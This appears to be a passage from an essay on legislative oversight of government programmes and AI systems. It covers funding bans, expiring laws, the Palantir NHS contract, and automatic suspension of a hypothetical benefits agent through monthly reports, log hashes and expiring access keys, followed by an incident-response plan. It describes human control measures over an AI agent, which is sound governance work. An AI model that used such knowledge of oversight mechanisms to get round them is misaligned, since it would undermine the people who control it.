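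The House of Commons can also order the government to produce papers. On 13 November 2018 it demanded the attorney general's full legal advice on the agreement for leaving the European Union. The government published a summary instead. On 4 December the House found ministers in contempt by 311 votes to 293, and the government released the full advice the next day. Australian legislators needed this kind of document during Robodebt and didn't get it. The order worked within weeks because the government had no majority of its own, but most governments can defeat such a motion.

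Contempt has less effect on people outside the government. The Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. Dominic Cummings, who had directed a campaign to leave the EU, refused to give evidence to a committee. The House formally admonished him in April 2019, but he became the prime minister's chief adviser three months later.

A vote of no confidence needs only a simple majority. In 1979 the Commons brought down James Callaghan's government by 311 votes to 310. But the software stays in place after such a vote removes the ministers, and members of the governing party seldom want to risk an election over a benefits system. Even a resignation may change little. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the Dutch benefits scandal, and a year later he was leading the next government.

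### How Congress ended Total Information Awareness

A legislature that controls the budget can end a programme without proving that anyone broke a rule. Congress did this in 2003 to Total Information Awareness, a project of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to find terrorists by searching for suspicious patterns in records such as travel bookings, purchases and medical files. Newspaper reports about the project in November 2002 had caused an outcry over the privacy of ordinary Americans.

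In a budget law of 20 February 2003, Congress cut off research money after 90 days unless the Pentagon delivered a detailed report or the president certified that stopping would endanger national security. The law also banned using the technology on Americans without a further law. The Pentagon delivered its report on 20 May, a day before the deadline, and renamed the project Terrorism Information Awareness. In September, Congress barred all spending on the project under that name and closed Poindexter's office.

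The September law exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" used in foreign counterterrorism intelligence. A classified annex described them, so the public couldn't see which tools Congress had exempted. Agencies could use the tools only in military operations abroad, or in intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who weren't US citizens.

In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the project's most important parts had moved to a research group at the NSA's headquarters. According to the documents and unnamed sources he cited, both parts had new names, and some of the same contractors were still working on them. When Senator Ron Wyden asked about this at a public hearing, the intelligence official Michael Hayden offered to answer only in a closed session.

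The ban ended the named programme and its office, and the exemption may have made the transfer lawful. But a member who had voted to stop the project could easily have believed that all the work had stopped. The limits on use were probably the more valuable part of the law because they applied to whichever agency received the tools, although outsiders still had no way to check whether that agency complied.

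A funding ban for the benefits agency should therefore describe what the software does. A ban on "the income-checking agent" would have no effect once the agency bought a replacement with another name. The law could instead forbid spending funds provided "under this or any other Act" on software that suspends a payment without an officer's decision. American officials who knowingly violate such a ban commit a crime under the Antideficiency Act, although apparently nobody has ever been prosecuted for it.

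### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

Most of these powers belong to the majority. In 2025 Democrats on the House oversight committee, then in the minority, tried to find out how the Department of Government Efficiency was using AI. They said the administration had not answered their earlier requests. Representative Melanie Stansbury introduced a resolution of inquiry, a formal House demand for facts that the executive holds.

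The request described in House Oversight Democrats' *Resolution of Inquiry* would require the president to disclose how agencies were using AI, what data they had put into it, and which spending, programmes or staff AI had identified for cuts. He would also have to hand over any warnings from employees that the work broke privacy law or that agencies had left AI uses out of their inventories. These warnings could be especially useful because they would show what officials knew at the time.

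A committee has 14 legislative days to report a resolution of inquiry back to the House. If it misses the deadline, supporters can force the House to decide whether to take the resolution up. A majority can easily prevent this by reporting the resolution unfavourably or by changing how the House counts the days. In spring 2025 the Republican majority adopted a rule under which no day until the end of September counted for resolutions of inquiry. Even a resolution that passes is the act of only one chamber, so the president can refuse it without breaking a law.

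The executive can also refuse to obey a law that the legislature has passed. In the annual defence law for fiscal 2026, Congress required more reports and notifications about troop deployments and changes of leadership. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy magazine, says that the administration has denied Congress's authority to limit its power or has refused outright to follow the law's directions. The article, written before the November 2026 elections, concludes that Congress can't legally enforce such requirements against a disobedient executive and must use oversight, impeachment or its control of funding.

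This commentary comes from people who want Congress to assert itself, and its conclusion goes a little too far. Courts can order the executive to obey a statute if someone harmed by the violation sues. But a missing report to Congress seldom harms anyone in a way a court would recognise, so the conclusion is largely right about the reporting duties that committees depend on. The new Democratic majorities will be able to issue subpoenas, but they will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to change the law.

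Officials can also delay a committee without disputing its powers. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 because its reference list contained fictitious sources. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him saying this had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the draft. On 17 November his department was due to brief a parliamentary committee on the new version.

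iAfrica reports that the acting head of the department was at a technology festival with the deputy minister. Jeanette Morwane, the senior official responsible for the policy, told MPs that she had no mandate to lead the delegation, so the committee postponed the item and decided to write to the department for an explanation. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that the officials had no mandate to brief MPs at all.

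Morwane may have been following an ordinary rule about who speaks for the department, and the dispute was about a policy document rather than a fault in an AI system. But the delay came at a bad time for MPs, because the drafters had to send their revised policy to the minister by 30 November. South Africa's constitution lets a committee summon any person to give evidence under oath. The committee could have used that power to call Morwane as a witness in her own right, and then it would not have mattered who led the delegation.

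### When the government depends on the vendor

A legislature may have the votes to stop a system and still hesitate because nobody else can do the work. British MPs faced this problem in 2026 with the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects records held by different hospitals and health bodies. A group led by the American company Palantir runs it under a contract worth up to £330 million. An order to stop an AI system that had exceeded its mandate would face the same problem, though MPs were not accusing the platform of this.

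*What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) reports that the contract began in March 2024 with a three-year commitment and could be extended to seven years. A break clause allowed the government to leave at the end of the three years if it told Palantir by December 2026. On 3 June the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) warned that the public sector depended on a few large technology companies and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable with this". It urged the government to use the break clause and publish a fully costed exit plan by the end of the year, as Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reports. The health committee also opposed an extension.

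The Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), a notice dated 22 October, says the government's reply neither accepted nor rejected the call to leave. The government did promise a strategy against dependence on single vendors. In November a review for ministers concluded that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026).

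On 16 November Frith extended the contract to 2029. He called the extra two years "a bridge, not the destination" and said a tender for a new contract would start in late 2027 and take about 18 months (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*).

The government's timetable explains much of the result. If a tender takes 18 months, one for a replacement in March 2027 had to start by September 2025, nine months before the committee published its report. After the report, the government waited until the autumn of 2026, which left four months. Ministers could truthfully say that a quick switch was impractical, but their own delay was part of the reason.

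Campaigners dispute that the government had to extend the contract. The campaign group Foxglove says Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends, according to europeanpowell's blog post *One end date is not an exit*. A written answer published by UK Parliament confirms that the contract has exit provisions but doesn't give that figure. If Foxglove is right, the NHS could have used the break clause and kept the software running until March 2029, when the extension also ends. The main difference is that Palantir would have known in 2026 that it was leaving.

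People also disagree about how dependent the NHS is on Palantir. The MP Martin Wrigley, quoted in TechRadar's *Government considers break clause in Palantir’s £330 million NHS data contract*, says the NHS is paying for a subscription that will leave it with no software or intellectual property. NHS England and Palantir say the contract contains safeguards against lock-in. Reports of low use complicate the case for keeping the platform. Of the 139 hospital trusts that NHS England counted as live in June, 52 used none of the platform's applications, according to an official cited in The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*. Removing the platform from those 52 should disrupt very little, so the government could have planned a gradual exit that began with them.

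Legislators need to measure dependence well before a contract comes up for renewal. Two American companies supply up to 80% of the cloud services the British government buys. But the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, says in The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026) that officials "don't know the exact level of dependence". A register could include the last date an agency can give notice and how long a replacement would take.

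The benefits agency should also know how it would manage without its agent. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to compare two incomes and write a letter, the agent's 50,000 letters a month would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly 56 full-time staff. The agency probably doesn't have 56 spare caseworkers, but about six could handle the tenth of cases with the largest differences, provided some staff still know how to do the work. Running without the agent for one week a year would test whether they do. The contract should give the agency its own copies of the logs, instructions and test cases, because a new vendor would need them.

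### Limits that take effect without a new vote

Because it is hard to assemble a majority after something has gone wrong, legislatures sometimes write the consequence into the original law. The simplest way is to include an expiry date. A president and 34 senators can keep a system running if the law has no end date, but if the law expires, either chamber can end the system by declining to renew it.

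The NSA's bulk collection of phone records shows how quickly an expiring law can stop a programme. The law the government relied on expired at the end of 31 May 2015 because the Senate had not agreed on a replacement, and the NSA had stopped collecting by that evening. Two days later Congress passed a new law that let collection resume for six months and then banned it. The expiry left Congress to decide what the rules should be, but it meant the programme's supporters had to compromise to get anything at all.

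A law can also make a system's authority depend on whether the agency performs a duty, as the first Total Information Awareness law did when it tied funding to a report. The benefits mandate could require the agency to send the audit institution a monthly count of actions and the latest hash of its log. If either failed to arrive, the agent's authority would lapse until it did, so the agency could no longer hide a bad month by not reporting.

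There are serious arguments against automatic suspension:

- It can harm the people the system serves. Pausing an agent that writes letters about income does little damage, but pausing one that pays benefits could leave thousands of people without money.
- It can punish trivial failures. If an innocent delay makes the report late in 2% of months, the chance of at least one needless suspension during the 24-month mandate is 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. A grace period of ten days that cut the monthly risk to 0.2% would reduce this to about 5%.
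- It rewards punctuality more than honesty. An agency can send a false or empty report on time, and a stiff penalty for lateness may encourage it to do so.
- It gives power to anyone who can block the report. A vendor in a dispute over payment, or an intruder who disables the agency's email, could shut the system down.
- It still depends on someone to obey. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end military hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration continued bombing Libya beyond that limit by arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities".

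The Libyan case suggests choosing a trigger that leaves little to interpret, such as a file's failure to arrive by the tenth of the month. People can argue for months about whether an agency has "adequately supervised" an agent. In the United States, a plain trigger also reduces the difficulty from *Bowsher*, because GAO would only record a date and the statute would set the consequence. A president could still object, as Bush did.

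Software can do part of the enforcing. The agent needs a digital key to open the claims database and the mailing system. The department that runs the government's payment and mailing systems could issue keys that expire each month, and issue a new one only after the auditor has acknowledged the report. Without a new key, the agent would stop. An agency that wanted to ignore the law would then need another department's help. It might get that help, since both departments serve the same government, but defiance would be slower and more visible.

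Automatic suspension therefore suits the benefits agent well, because a pause does little harm and staff can handle the urgent cases. For a system that people depend on every day, the law could increase the penalty in stages. If the agency misses a report, the law might first bar it from expanding the system, then require an officer to approve every action, and require a shutdown only after a fixed period.

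### After 40 wrongful suspensions

Suppose the benefits agency has just discovered that its agent suspended 40 people's payments. The order of its next steps matters because some harm grows each day and some evidence is easy to lose.

1. Within an hour, the agency switches the agent off and removes its account's permission to change payments. The mandate already requires the agency to stop the agent, so nobody has to vote. Technicians save the log, the settings and the model version before they repair anything, because a repair could erase the cause.
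2. On the same day, the agency restores all 40 payments. An officer can review doubtful claims later under the ordinary rules.
3. Within two days, the agency and the vendor both notify the committee and the audit institution. The committee's chair writes to the agency, the vendor and the department that runs the payment system, telling them to keep all their records. The letter names the records the committee wants and the date by which it wants them.
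4. Over the next two weeks, the auditor uses the bank's list of reduced payments to look for other victims, including those of the agency's older program. If she finds 400 more, the committee is no longer dealing with one careless instruction.
5. In the third week, the committee holds a hearing with the caseworker who gave the instruction, the technician who left the permission open, the responsible official and an engineer from the vendor. It asks each of them how they know what they say. If the agency has withheld records, the committee seeks copies from the vendor and the payments department, and starts the procedure for a subpoena or an order for papers.
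6. By the sixth week, the committee publishes its findings and its conditions for a restart. The auditor should confirm that the permission is gone, give a test copy of the agent the instruction that caused the suspensions, and run about 3,000 varied test cases without a suspension. An American committee can't legally veto the restart, but it can warn the agency that its next budget depends on meeting the conditions.
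7. In the next budget, the legislature bans spending on any software that suspends payments without an officer's decision, and adds the automatic suspension for missing reports.

Keeping the agent off for six weeks would delay about 70,000 letters and let some overpayments continue for longer, though the agency could recover part of that money later. It is reasonable to accept this to find out whether the 40 suspensions were the only ones.

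If the agency restarts the agent without meeting the conditions, the committee should ask its chamber for an immediate funding ban and publish the auditor's evidence so that claimants can use it in court. The committee should usually get officials' testimony before seeking their dismissal, because people who expect to lose their jobs have good reason to say as little as possible. But an official who destroys records or knowingly gives the committee a false account should lose control of the evidence at once.
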